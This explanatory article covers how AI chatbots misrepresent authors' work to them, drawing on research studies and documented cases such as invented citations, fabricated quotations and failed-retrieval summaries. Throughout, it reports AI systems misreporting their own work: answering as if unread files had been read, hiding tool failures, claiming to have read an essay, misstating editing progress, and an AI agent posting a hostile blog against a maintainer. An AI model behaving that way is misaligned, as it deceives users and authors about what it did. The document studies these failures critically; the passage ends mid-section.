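# When AI systems misrepresent an author's work to the author

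## What it means for a model to fabricate engagement with an author's work

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write about particular books, papers, court rulings and stories, sometimes to the person who wrote them. Many of these accounts are accurate, but in others the chatbot invents an argument, a quotation or a whole title, and the reply still reads as if someone who knows the text well wrote it.

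Suppose that in 2014 a historian published "The Empty Ledger", an article on poor relief in Norfolk parishes around 1600. She argued that churchwardens left many payments to the poor out of their account books, so historians who trust the books underestimate how much the parishes gave. Years later she asks a chatbot what it thinks of the article. The chatbot calls it a landmark, credits her with showing that relief collapsed in the 1590s when parishes ran out of money, and praises her moving use of paupers' letters. She never argued that relief collapsed and she used no letters, and someone who knew only the title might have guessed much the same things about the article.

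The reply is fabricated engagement, which is text that presents itself as based on reading a particular work but whose specific claims about that work the model made up. An attribution is any statement that a named person wrote, said or argued something. The historian is the source's author, the person who wrote the work the model describes, and she is also the one reading the description. Most people who ask a chatbot about an article have not read it, so they would have no reason to doubt what the reply says about the paupers' letters.

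### How a model comes to describe a text

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, which adjusts billions of numerical settings inside the model but does not give it a library to consult later. The model may retain enough about a book that thousands of documents quote and discuss to summarize it well, but only the title and author's name of a little-read article, or nothing at all. It can generate equally smooth prose about either. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes the persistence of hallucinations to this way of generating text, and adds that web search improves accuracy without eliminating them.

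What goes wrong depends a good deal on what the model had in front of it when it generated the reply.

If there was no document and no search result, the model was answering from what it learned in training. One would expect wholesale inventions here, such as books the author never wrote, quotations that appear nowhere, or a thesis that belongs to somebody else in the same field. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, classes such output as extrinsic, meaning that it conflicts with the training data and that nothing in the user's input can support or refute it. The historian's question contained no text of the article, so anyone checking the reply has to find the article first.

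Many chatbots can also answer from documents they fetch by searching or opening a link, which is called retrieval. Retrieval often fails because a website blocks the chatbot, the file reader breaks, a paywall lets through only the abstract, or the software cuts a long file short. The model still has the user's request and usually a title, which are enough for it to guess at the contents. A reply based on that guess also falsely implies that the model opened the document. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) warned early on that people kept pasting links into ChatGPT, which could not open them at the time, and got answers that looked as if it had read the page. The problem continued after chatbots gained web access. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, Willison described a case in which the chatbot could browse but the site had blocked it.

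The same thing happens in ordinary chats. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with two OpenAI models that had no internet access. In 221 of them, the user appeared to expect the model to reach a web page or another online resource. The model explicitly said it could not do something in only about a quarter of these, although the count came from a search for set phrases and missed softer warnings. In one conversation, the model listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. Such guesses are sometimes right. When asked for code to analyse a famous dataset about the passengers of the Titanic, the model used the correct column names, presumably because so much of its training text mentions them, but it invented the columns for an obscure weather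 dataset. Similarly, a famous author could get a decent summary from a chatbot that never opened the link, and might conclude that it had.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, created such failures on purpose. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that depended on reading or downloading a file, and sabotaged each one:

- With the file reader disabled, the models answered without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. The range ran from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.
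- When the file opened but was incomplete, ambiguous or beside the point, the average rose to 76%.
- When the researchers placed a readable file with a similar name next to an unreadable one, the models used the substitute without mentioning it in 54% of cases.
- Asked to download a document that did not exist, the models wrote one themselves in 45% of cases and gave no hint that it was synthetic.

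The higher figure for files that opened is the worrying one for authors, because a paywalled article is much like such a file in that the page loads but the argument is missing. In several logs, a line such as "No results found!" appears just before a confident answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that models treat error messages as minor glitches because the messages are brief notes on single steps, with no instructions about what to do next.

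These percentages probably overstate the risk in a casual conversation. Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, and when the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Even among these models, results varied with the type of failure. GPT-5 always reported that a document did not exist, but it failed to report the broken file reader in 62.5% of cases.

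Developers now test for this separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 distinguishes factual hallucinations, which are errors about the world (such as a fabricated citation), from situational ones, which are errors about the model's own circumstances (such as responding to a file the user never attached). One of its tests uses 500 prompts that refer to something missing, where the honest response is to ask for it.

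When a model has the full text, the standard is faithfulness, meaning that its description agrees with what the text says. Errors here tend to be smaller and easier to prove. A summary may reverse a claim. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and a summary stating that the regulator rejected it. A summary may also add a claim. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a summary of an article about Paris places Europe's largest rainforest there. Anthropic tracks a related fault, "input hallucination", in which a model misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the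 newer model does this significantly less than its predecessors in simulated conversations.

An author usually cannot tell from the reply alone which of these things happened, and a single conversation may include more than one of them. *When The Oracle Lies* describes a model that guessed at an essay's content from its title, made up a second account when the essayist complained, and gave a roughly accurate but flattering summary once he pasted in the whole essay.

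### Types of error

The table returns to the historian and gives one example of each error.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A work that does not exist | The chatbot congratulates her on a 2017 book, *Bread and Vestry*. She has written no such book. |
| A real work by someone else | It credits her with a colleague's well-known study of the Poor Law. |
| An invented quotation | It quotes her as calling the ledger "a monument to forgetting". The phrase is not in the article. |
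| A wrong or reversed thesis | It reports her view as being that parishes gave less than their books record. |
| Views blended with those of colleagues | It combines her point about missing payments with a rival's theory that churchwardens were stealing. |
| Specific-sounding praise without content | It admires her "unusually nuanced handling of the archival material". |

Researchers have studied invented and misattributed works the most, because they can check in a database whether a reference is real. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. Formatting slips and incomplete references do not count. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning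 conference. One of them credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in a real engineering journal, which never published it. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 66% of the 100 were complete inventions and another 27% had some corrupted details. The same paper found that models made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even when they had real search results to work from.

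These checks don't catch errors about what a work argues. A reference to "The Empty Ledger" with the right author, journal and year passes the *CiteAudit* test, even if the sentence it supports wrongly says the historian argues that relief collapsed. Figures on fake citations therefore leave out reversed theses, blended views and most invented quotations, which an author may well mind more than a garbled page number.

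Empty praise is an awkward case because it may contain no false statement about the article. "Nuanced handling of the archival material" would suit almost any work of history. But the model falsely implies that it read the article before praising it.

### Misreading, disagreement and lying

Authors are not neutral judges of descriptions of their own work, so they need a fair test for what counts as a fabrication. One useful test is to ask which passage the description is based on. In the case of the paupers' letters, there is no such passage. If the model had instead been given the article and mistaken a summary of an opponent's view for the historian's own, it would have misread a real passage, as human reviewers sometimes do. If the reply had said that her argument depends heavily on the records of two parishes, and the article does rely on them that much, the reading would be legitimate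 even if she disliked it.

The line between misreading and fabrication is not always clear. A model that received half the article and guessed the rest has done some of both, so in practice one has to judge each claim separately.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as output inconsistent with its source, whether or not it is factually correct. If the historian misdated a harvest failure, a faithful summary repeats her mistake. The chatbot's statement that relief collapsed in the 1590s misrepresents her work even if it is true, because it attributes to her a claim that isn't in the article.

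Whether a response counts as fabrication can also depend on the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that what counts as a hallucination can depend on the context and the expected scope of the output. If the historian had asked the chatbot to guess her argument from the title, its answer about the collapse of relief would have been a fair attempt. Guo and colleagues scored responses by a similar rule, treating made-up content as honest whenever the model disclosed that it was made up.

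Writers disagree about whether any of this amounts to lying. A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, thought that an invented study turned from "bullshit" into a lie when ChatGPT admitted the fabrication and apologised. Shao argues instead that these systems have neither intent nor the awareness needed to recognise a false statement. The claim about awareness is now harder to make without qualification, because Anthropic's researchers have found cases in which a model's internal activity appeared to mark a statement as made up, yet the model presented it anyway. The definition of fabricated engagement given above does not depend on whether the model is lying. Nor does the definition of "deception" used by Guo and colleagues, which covers any final report that makes a task look more successful than the record of the model's actions shows it to be.

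### Two settings

In the historian's case, the author talks to the model directly. She knows that a machine generated the reply, and she can object or paste in the article. She also shaped the answer by supplying a title to guess from and by writing "my article", which indicated that a compliment would please her.

In the other setting, a third party sends the author AI-generated text, such as a referee's report, an invitation to speak that praises her latest book, or a student's thesis. The author may not know that an AI system was involved, and she can't see whether a search failed along the way. The sender may not know that the text is wrong. Sometimes nobody sends her anything, and she comes across the error in print. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. One of them gave a real paper's title,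 venue and identifier, but listed as its authors several prominent scholars in the field who had not written it and had published nothing together that year. The citing paper's authors and reviewers missed the mistake, which those scholars would have seen at a glance.

### What the evidence has to settle

Authors' reports prove that models can fabricate engagement with a work, but they don't establish how often this happens, because people rarely post about an accurate summary. Measuring the rate requires studies that ask models the same questions about many works or many people, and that distinguish between answers given from memory, after a failed retrieval, and with the text available.

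It is also unclear why authors see errors that others miss. The obvious explanation is that they know the work, but models may also do worse on little-known writing whose only expert is its author.

Another question is whether developers can get models to express uncertainty. A model might decline to answer or reply "I don't know," which researchers call abstention. It might also answer with confidence that matches how often it is right, which is called calibration. Either would have served the historian better than the reply she got, though a model that abstains whenever it is slightly unsure would also withhold many accurate answers. Anthropic's factual tests score this trade-off by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting each abstention as zero, so a model gains from guessing only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

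## Cases in which authors caught the error

Several writers have published conversations in which a chatbot misdescribed their work to them. Others learned from a stranger's email, a citation alert or a news story that someone had credited them with words they never wrote. The published conversations are easier to study because anyone can follow the error through the whole exchange.

### Authors who asked a chatbot about their own work

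Amanda Guinzburg, an essayist, asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link in a letter to a literary agent. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) reproduces the exchange in unedited screenshots. ChatGPT discussed the essays, but it quoted lines she had not written and responded as if it had opened links that did not work. She began to wonder whether it was reading the essays, and it eventually became obvious that it was not. ChatGPT apologized repeatedly during the exchange.

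Retrieval had failed here, and the model invented quotations, which let Guinzburg catch the error. She wanted a judgement about which essays would suit an agent, and a recommendation to send one essay rather than another contains nothing an author can check. If ChatGPT had left out the quotations, she might well have taken its advice.

*When The Oracle Lies* describes its author's attempt to repeat an experiment he had read about on Substack, in which a writer showed ChatGPT some of their work and got a string of falsehoods. He could no longer find the post, but he remembered that the writer called the experience a "Black Mirror moment", after the television series. The post was probably Guinzburg's, which makes the same comparison. For his own test, he sent ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a link to his essay "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis.

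The essay is about the excitement of building apps with AI and the hollow feeling that followed. It shares its title with a 1984 television film starring Raúl Juliá, which the author had not mentioned to ChatGPT. ChatGPT said it had pulled the article from Substack, then analysed it as an essay about the film, listing strengths and areas to push further and giving a link to watch the film free. When the author asked whether it had read the piece or guessed from the title, ChatGPT said it had assumed the subject from the title but had now read the real essay. It then described a meditation on emotional repression among men of the author's generation and on grief for his brother, though he has never had a brother.

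The film is easy to explain, because the reply cited Wikipedia and YouTube, where a search for the title would lead. The brother seems to come from treating the title as a metaphor, since the second account compared unprocessed emotions to a debt and the writer's state to a drained bank account. An intermediate page on the website still hid the essay's text, so ChatGPT had the same title to work from, plus the information that the film was wrong. Its apology plausibly explained the first answer but was no reason to trust the second. One of the essayist's readers reported that ChatGPT also misdescribed a newsletter whose title was a pun, apologised, and misdescribed it again.

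A chatbot can also mislead an author about its progress on a text. In *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind*, Tim gave ChatGPT an editing job and eventually asked whether it was being honest with him. It replied that it had not started, said it was not designed for long-term analysis, and expressed regret and shame. When he told it to make the edits at once, it finished in under five minutes, which makes its explanation hard to believe.

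### Two early cases from 2023

Before most chatbots could search the web, they answered questions about authors from their training data. During this period, two academics tested ChatGPT on their own records and carefully checked its claims.

Herb Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, published an annotated transcript of his exchange with ChatGPT in *Errors From ChatGPT* (Lin, 2023). He first asked what Herb Lin believes about phishing. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to his personal beliefs and that he "likely" favoured strong security practices, but it also stated that he had advocated strong passwords. When Lin asked for a reference for that advocacy, ChatGPT produced, without hedging, a quotation from testimony to Congress with a full citation. Lin then asked about his own career and his views on diversity.

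| What ChatGPT attributed to Lin | What Lin found |
|---|---|
| Testimony to the House science committee in 2016, with a quotation about weak and reused passwords | A hearing of that name took place, but he did not testify, and no witness mentioned password reuse. |
| Teaching at Stanford, Berkeley and Johns Hopkins | He had lectured at Berkeley but never taught there, and he had never taught or spoken at Johns Hopkins. |
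| A 2018 article, with a quotation about the value of a diverse workforce | He has never written an article that touches on the subject. |
| A 2017 article with Greg Shannon, "Why Diversity Matters in Cybersecurity", in *IEEE Security & Privacy* | The journal is real, but it has no article at the cited pages. He has never written anything with Shannon. |
| Testimony to the Senate intelligence committee on 9 February 2016, with a hearing number | The committee met that day to hear the heads of the intelligence agencies. The number belongs to a hearing about cosmetics. |

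When Lin asked for the 2018 article, ChatGPT apologised for any confusion, replied that it had not given a specific citation for it, and offered a 2017 article as an example of the same views. Lin's request for evidence exposed the first invention but also led ChatGPT to invent a second article, this time with a co-author, a volume number and a summary of the argument.

ChatGPT described Lin's opinions correctly. He does favour strong passwords and diversity in the security workforce, and he wrote that he would happily have said what ChatGPT quoted him as saying about diversity. But he had never written or spoken about diversity in that workforce. In the historian's case, by contrast, the chatbot gave her a view she did not hold. A reader could learn what Lin thinks from ChatGPT's answer, but anyone who repeated the quotation would be attributing to him a statement he never made.

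The claim that he had testified was plausible enough that even Lin wondered whether it was true, and he looked up the hearings to make sure. He could reject some of the errors in the table from memory, such as the co-author he had never worked with. For others, he had to search committee transcripts and a journal's table of contents, which any reader with a reason to check could also have done.

In *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, a post on his blog, the philosopher Daniel Little (2023) reported that he had asked ChatGPT several times to summarize his book *Confronting Evil in History*. The book came out in October 2022, but the model's training texts ended in 2021. In January 2023, ChatGPT gave a surprisingly detailed description. Over the following weeks, it replied that it had no information about the book and suggested that the book might have appeared after the training data ended. On 23 March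 it described the book again, discussing compassion, the famine in Soviet Ukraine known as the Holodomor, and the idea that human nature changes with history.

Little had no complaint about this part of the conversation. Some of the content could have come from his earlier writing or from his own questions. He then asked for quotations that explained his "historicized theory of human nature". ChatGPT gave five, each with a page number, but none of them is in the book. It cited page 97 for the last one, and the book has 68 pages.

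Little also asked ChatGPT whether anyone had reviewed his 2020 book, *A New Social Ontology of Government*. ChatGPT invented three reviews in real journals, credited them to scholars who would have been suitable reviewers, and quoted from each. One of the invented quotations called the book a "tour de force". When Little objected, ChatGPT apologised, said it could not search for current reviews, and recommended several academic databases, which would have been a good answer to his original question.

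Little's repeated attempts are valuable because few authors report asking more than once. For some weeks ChatGPT declined to answer and gave more or less the right reason. An author who had asked only then would have concluded that ChatGPT declines when it lacks the information. It is not clear why the behaviour changed. OpenAI may have altered the system between January and March, and a chatbot's answers also vary from one conversation to the next.

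### References to work that does not exist

Most invented references reach their supposed authors through someone else's manuscript. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who also edits an academic journal, was reading a submission that cited a 2021 article attributed to him, "Education governance and datafication" in the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, explains that he had not written the article, although he had published in that journal and regularly wrote about all three subjects in the title. He adds that it is ill-advised to cite a non-existent paper by one of a journal's editors when submitting to that journal.

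A web search turned up the same title, this time listed as a 2022 article in *Education and Information Technologies* with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson has written with Piattoeva, but they never published that paper.

The reference had 43 citations on Google Scholar by the time the librarian Aaron Tay looked into it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) explains how an article that does not exist can collect so many. When a paper indexed by Google Scholar contains a reference that matches no known document, Google Scholar may still create a record for the cited work and add later citations to it. This helps with old books and print-only articles, which are real but not online, but it also gives an invented article an entry in a database that many researchers trust.

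Tay then asked ChatGPT to find the article. The free version replied that the article existed and linked to a page on another journal's website, but that page was a paper that cited the article. A paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors, but the result depended on how Tay phrased the question. Unlike in Guinzburg's case, the search worked and the page was genuine, but the page repeated somebody else's mistake. If an author in Williamson's position asked a chatbot about the article, it might therefore tell him that he wrote it and give a link as proof.

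It is unclear whether a language model invented the reference. Williamson raised it as an example of a problem he associates with generative AI. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models*, which studied this reference, argues that such citations are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Tay is more doubtful, because some of the papers that cite the article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people have long garbled references by copying them carelessly or merging two similar papers. He adds that the citing papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may also be wrong. The combination of real parts doesn't settle the matter, because a scholar who confused two articles by Williamson and Piattoeva would produce much the same reference. It seems clear that both people and chatbots have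 since helped to spread it. *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (University of Edinburgh, March 2026) reported that Williamson had described to *The Observer* how the phantom article took on a "life of its own".

Other scholars have learned of a fake citation when someone asked them for the work. Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* opens with an adjunct professor who wrote to Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore, who often collaborate, for a copy of their 2023 paper on instructional presence in online courses. He hoped to share it with his students. The paper did not exist, but the reference named a real journal in which Moore had published. Its link led only to an error message. According to the extract from the article on Briefly, a news aggregator, hardly anyone except Hodges and Moore could have recognised the fake without further research.

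In *Hallucinating Josh Blackman*, the law professor Josh Blackman recounts that a colleague at another school emailed him to ask whether he had written "The Most Dangerous Man On the Supreme Court" for the *Charleston Law Review*, which a student had cited in a paper. Blackman replied that he had never written the article or published in that journal. The title sounds like something a combative legal commentator might write, which may be why the professor asked him before concluding that the article was fake.

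Editors are well placed to catch fake references to their own work, but they also let others through. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial written by people whose job includes checking references. One commenter noted that the fake references included a paper on self-censorship credited to John Skrentny, who had not written it.

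In most of these cases AI is the likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. Guillaume Cabanac's case is better documented. Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, develops methods for detecting fabricated papers. Early in 2026 Google Scholar alerted him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Naddaf and Quill (2026) quote him in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*: "I couldn't recognize my own reference." The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint.

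He reported the problem on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March. Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, explained that the team had used ChatGPT to help find relevant references, which they had "independently reviewed and verified". He said this one was a corrupted citation that came from a language model's suggestion and slipped in during drafting, without affecting the conclusions. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the team had verified the references, since checking this one against *Nature* would have exposed the error. But Duane's account establishes where the error came from and shows how a citation can make a real work look like a different one. The preprint exists, and the team may have meant to cite it, but a reader who followed the reference would not have found it.

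### A publisher's summary and a news site's quotations

Madison Williams-Hoffman's case is unusual because the AI system described a real paper on the publisher's own website. The paper, the chemistry doctoral student's first peer-reviewed article as lead author, was about radioactive particles left by British atomic bomb tests in the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that in March 2025 she found AI-generated questions and answers just below the abstract. According to one answer, the study rested on three measurements.

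The study actually used 51. Her team had collected 11 samples of seabed, divided ten of them into 50 smaller batches for analysis, and used the last as a control. The AI system had apparently confused her methods with those of earlier research that she cited. By the test set out earlier, this is a misreading, because the figure probably came from an actual passage, though one describing someone else's work. The error was still serious. Three measurements could not have supported her conclusions, and she said that she would "toss" a paper in her field that analysed so few samples. A reader who trusted the summary would have blamed her for bad science and had no reason to suspect that the AI system was wrong.

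Nobody had told her about the questions and answers, so she did not know how long the mistake had been online. She needed several weeks and many messages to get it corrected. The publisher, Elsevier, later deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A spokeswoman said that the section had been part of a short trial with human oversight, that it was clearly labelled as AI-generated, and that links to the sources encouraged readers to verify the content. The labels confirm that AI was involved, which remains uncertain in many of the citation cases. To check the content, however, a reader would have had to go through the methods section of a technical paper, which is work a summary is meant to save. A colleague of Williams-Hoffman's who studies bushfires found similar errors in an AI summary of one of his papers and complained, but the journal's editors never answered.

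In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting software matplotlib, wrote on his blog about an AI agent that had attacked him online after he rejected its code. On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the affair, with several quotations that it attributed to his blog. One warned about the blurring "boundary between human intent and machine output". 404 Media confirmed in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that this sentence was not on the blog. Shambaugh said that he had not spoken to Ars Technica either, and wrote that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed" (quoted in PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*).

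Shambaugh posted a comment under the article to point this out. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reports that readers, including regulars on the site, also noticed that the quotations did not appear in the blog post to which the article linked. They had no special knowledge of Shambaugh's views, but they could check the quotations against the linked post, which was short and in plain English. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" in what appeared to be an isolated incident.

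There are two accounts of how it happened. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI systems. In a passage that OSNews quotes, he guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations, and that it made them up when it could not open the page. That would have been failed retrieval, as in Guinzburg's case. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took full responsibility and gave a different explanation. He was ill and working from bed when he tried an AI tool that was supposed to extract passages word for word. It refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and put it in the article as a quotation without checking it against the blog.

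Edwards was there, so his account deserves more weight than Shambaugh's guess. If it is right, ChatGPT had the full text, and a blocked website did not cause the error. It is unclear how much the model was at fault, because ChatGPT may have presented the sentences as quotations or Edwards may have mistaken a paraphrase for quotations. At the end of the month, Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars Technica had dismissed Edwards.

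### Messages nobody asked for, and court filings

In the dispute Ars Technica was covering, an AI agent also wrote uninvited about a person's work. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as posting online, with little supervision. An account called crabby-rathbun had offered matplotlib a small performance improvement. Willison (2026) thought the contribution was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it because the project did not allow AI contributions for that issue. The account responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping" and stating that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

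That sentence presents a rule about one issue as general hostility to AI agents. It is closer to a hostile reading than to fabricated engagement, though, because Shambaugh had made the decision and the post was an interpretation of it. It is also uncertain whether the agent acted by itself. Willison judged it autonomous enough to have written the reply, but 404 Media concluded from the public evidence that there was no way of knowing, and that a person might have been pretending to be an AI.

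In a typical scam aimed at book authors, the sender claims to represent a book club or a marketing service, praises one of the author's titles at length, and later asks for a fee. A chatbot makes these letters easy to personalize, because the sender can give it the publisher's description and a few readers' reviews and ask for a warm note. The praise may contain no factual error, but the author can test whether the sender has read the book by asking about something the description leaves out. Failing the test doesn't prove that AI wrote the letter, since swindlers were praising unread books long before chatbots.

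Judges are also authors, and lawyers' briefs sometimes credit them with rulings they never made. In *Mavy v. Commissioner*, a Social Security case in Arizona, the court ordered a lawyer to write to three judges whom a brief had credited with fictitious cases, so the judges did not have to come across the brief by chance. Cabanac depended on an automatic alert, and Williams-Hoffman would have benefited if Elsevier had had a similar duty to notify.

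### What case reports can establish

The strongest evidence in these cases doesn't depend on the author's word. Anyone can confirm that Little's book has no page 97, or look up the journal pages that Lin checked. Ars Technica and Duane conceded the errors and said that an AI tool had produced them. Only the essayist can vouch that he never had a brother, but he linked to the full conversation, and readers can check that his public essay doesn't mention one.

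A chatbot's own explanation of its error is weaker evidence. ChatGPT told the essayist that it had guessed from the title, which fitted the facts, but in the same message it claimed to have read the essay. The model generates its account of an error the same way it generated the error. Investigators therefore need logs of which pages the software opened, and authors rarely have them.

The cases are not fully independent either. *When The Oracle Lies* repeated an experiment from another writer's post, and its author chose to publish because the experiment went wrong. The results also depend on how an author asks. Lin and Little got their most detailed fabrications when they asked for references and quotations, which a model answering from memory is poorly equipped to supply. Someone who asked only for the general drift of Little's book would have found much less wrong. Both men used a 2023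 version of ChatGPT, so their results are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

These cases don't show how often such errors occur, because accurate summaries go unreported and so do errors that the author never discovers. Williamson happened to edit the journal that received the manuscript, and Hodges and Moore heard from a teacher who wanted a copy. Without those accidents, the errors would have gone uncounted. A dozen published complaints could equally come from a chatbot that misdescribes one author in five or from one that does so once in fifty thousand requests.

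## Studies in which authors and newsrooms graded AI accounts of their own work

To measure how often models misdescribe texts, researchers have to choose the texts in advance and have every account judged, including the accurate ones. The person who wrote the text is an obvious judge. Short-story writers have judged accounts of their own stories for a group at Columbia University, and journalists have done something close to this for the BBC and other public broadcasters.

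In these studies the model either had the text or could search for it, so the studies measure how well models report what they can read. They do not cover the titles and co-authors that a model may invent when it answers from memory.

### Nine writers and their unpublished stories

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, asked nine writers to grade AI summaries of their own short stories. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Each could submit up to five stories that had never appeared online, for $50 a story, and the researchers collected 25. They wanted unpublished work because a model can summarize a well-known story by repeating what critics and students have written about it, so a good summary would reveal little about how well the model had read the story. As a check, they measured how predictable the stories were to a small Llama model and found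 them all far less predictable than the opening chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in that model's training data.

In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers gave the stories to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2. They asked for summaries of about 400 words with some analysis, using only information from the story. GPT-4 and Claude could process a whole story at once, but Llama had to summarize the longer ones in pieces and then summarize those summaries. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

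The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, coverage of the important plot points, coherence (readability) and analysis. For analysis, they judged whether the summary included anything correct about the story's themes. The table shows how many summaries got the top mark.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
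| Claude 2.1 | 39% | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 20% |

All three models scored lowest on faithfulness. The paper's best-known finding is that each made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of its summaries. That figure appears to count every summary that scored below 4, which is a strict standard because a 3 meant the summary was mostly accurate but some details were unclear.

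Summaries rated 4 could still contain errors. Seven of the writers also highlighted individual mistakes, and the summaries they had rated 4 for faithfulness averaged 0.89 marked errors, against 0.87 for those rated 3 and more than three for those rated 1. The scale evidently separates bad summaries from decent ones, but it does not clearly separate a 3 from a 4, and the finding depends on that distinction.

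The writers marked 104 faithfulness errors, of which 62 were in Llama's summaries, 26 in Claude's and 16 in GPT-4's, an average of less than one per GPT-4 summary. The most common kinds of error concerned what a character did or felt. One summary gave a character a difficult relationship with her mother, when the two were close and the difficulty was that the mother had nearly died of cancer. In another story, Claude missed the narrator's attraction to a man called Arkady and assumed a more conventional romance. In both cases the model seems to have replaced the story's situation with a more familiar one.

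Most of these errors look like misreadings rather than inventions. In one story, the narrator is on a mountain summit and says, "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died there, but the AI summarized this as a decision to stay. A human reader might have made the same mistake, which shows a difficulty with using authors as judges. They know what they meant by a line but are less able to tell whether the line conveys it.

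All three models also scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, whose statements the reader is supposed to doubt. One such narrator says he wants a small, normal life and that a woman he has met is just like him. GPT-4 presented this as fact, writing that both wanted a simple life, although nothing else in the story suggests that she does.

Some writers complained that the summaries reused distinctive phrases from their stories without quotation marks, which they thought bordered on plagiarism.

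Authors can also be generous when they grade AI summaries. One writer was delighted by a summary because "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". Yet by the writers' own count, summaries with the top mark for analysis contained an average of 1.22 unsupported interpretations. The researchers suspect the writers were impressed to see any analysis at all. An author who likes a model's interpretation of her themes may be a poor judge of whether the story supports it, which matters for chatbots that tend to flatter.

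Subbiah and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the writers as graders. They gave GPT-4 and Claude each story and summary and asked them the same four questions. Both models overrated faithfulness. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top mark, whereas the writers gave it to 27%, and Claude's marks had almost no correlation with theirs (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). GPT-4's marks correlated better with the writers' (0.37), but it gave the top mark to 64% of its own summaries, whereas the writers gave it to 44%.

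The writers took about 5 to 10 minutes to grade the summaries of one story, while the researchers took 60 to 90 minutes. Most of the difference was presumably the time needed to read the story, which its author could skip. These times are rough estimates, not timed measurements. They show that authors grade faster, but the paper has no ratings from other readers to show whether authors are also more accurate.

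The sample was small and uneven. Four of the writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so one demanding writer could have shifted the averages. The models are also three years old. Anthropic's more recent tests, mentioned earlier, suggest that its newer models misrepresent supplied text less often, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The method would work just as well today if writers still have finished stories that no model has seen.

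### Readers in place of authors

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had readers, rather than the writers, judge AI summaries of books. They hired 14 people who had already read, for pleasure, fiction published in 2023 or 2024, and had five models summarize 26 of those books. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave their reasons, with quotations from the book where they could.

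The readers judged 91% of the claims faithful for Claude 3 Opus, a newer model than the Claude that the short-story writers had graded. Two versions of GPT-4 each scored 78%, GPT-3.5 scored 72%, and Mixtral, an open model, scored 69%.

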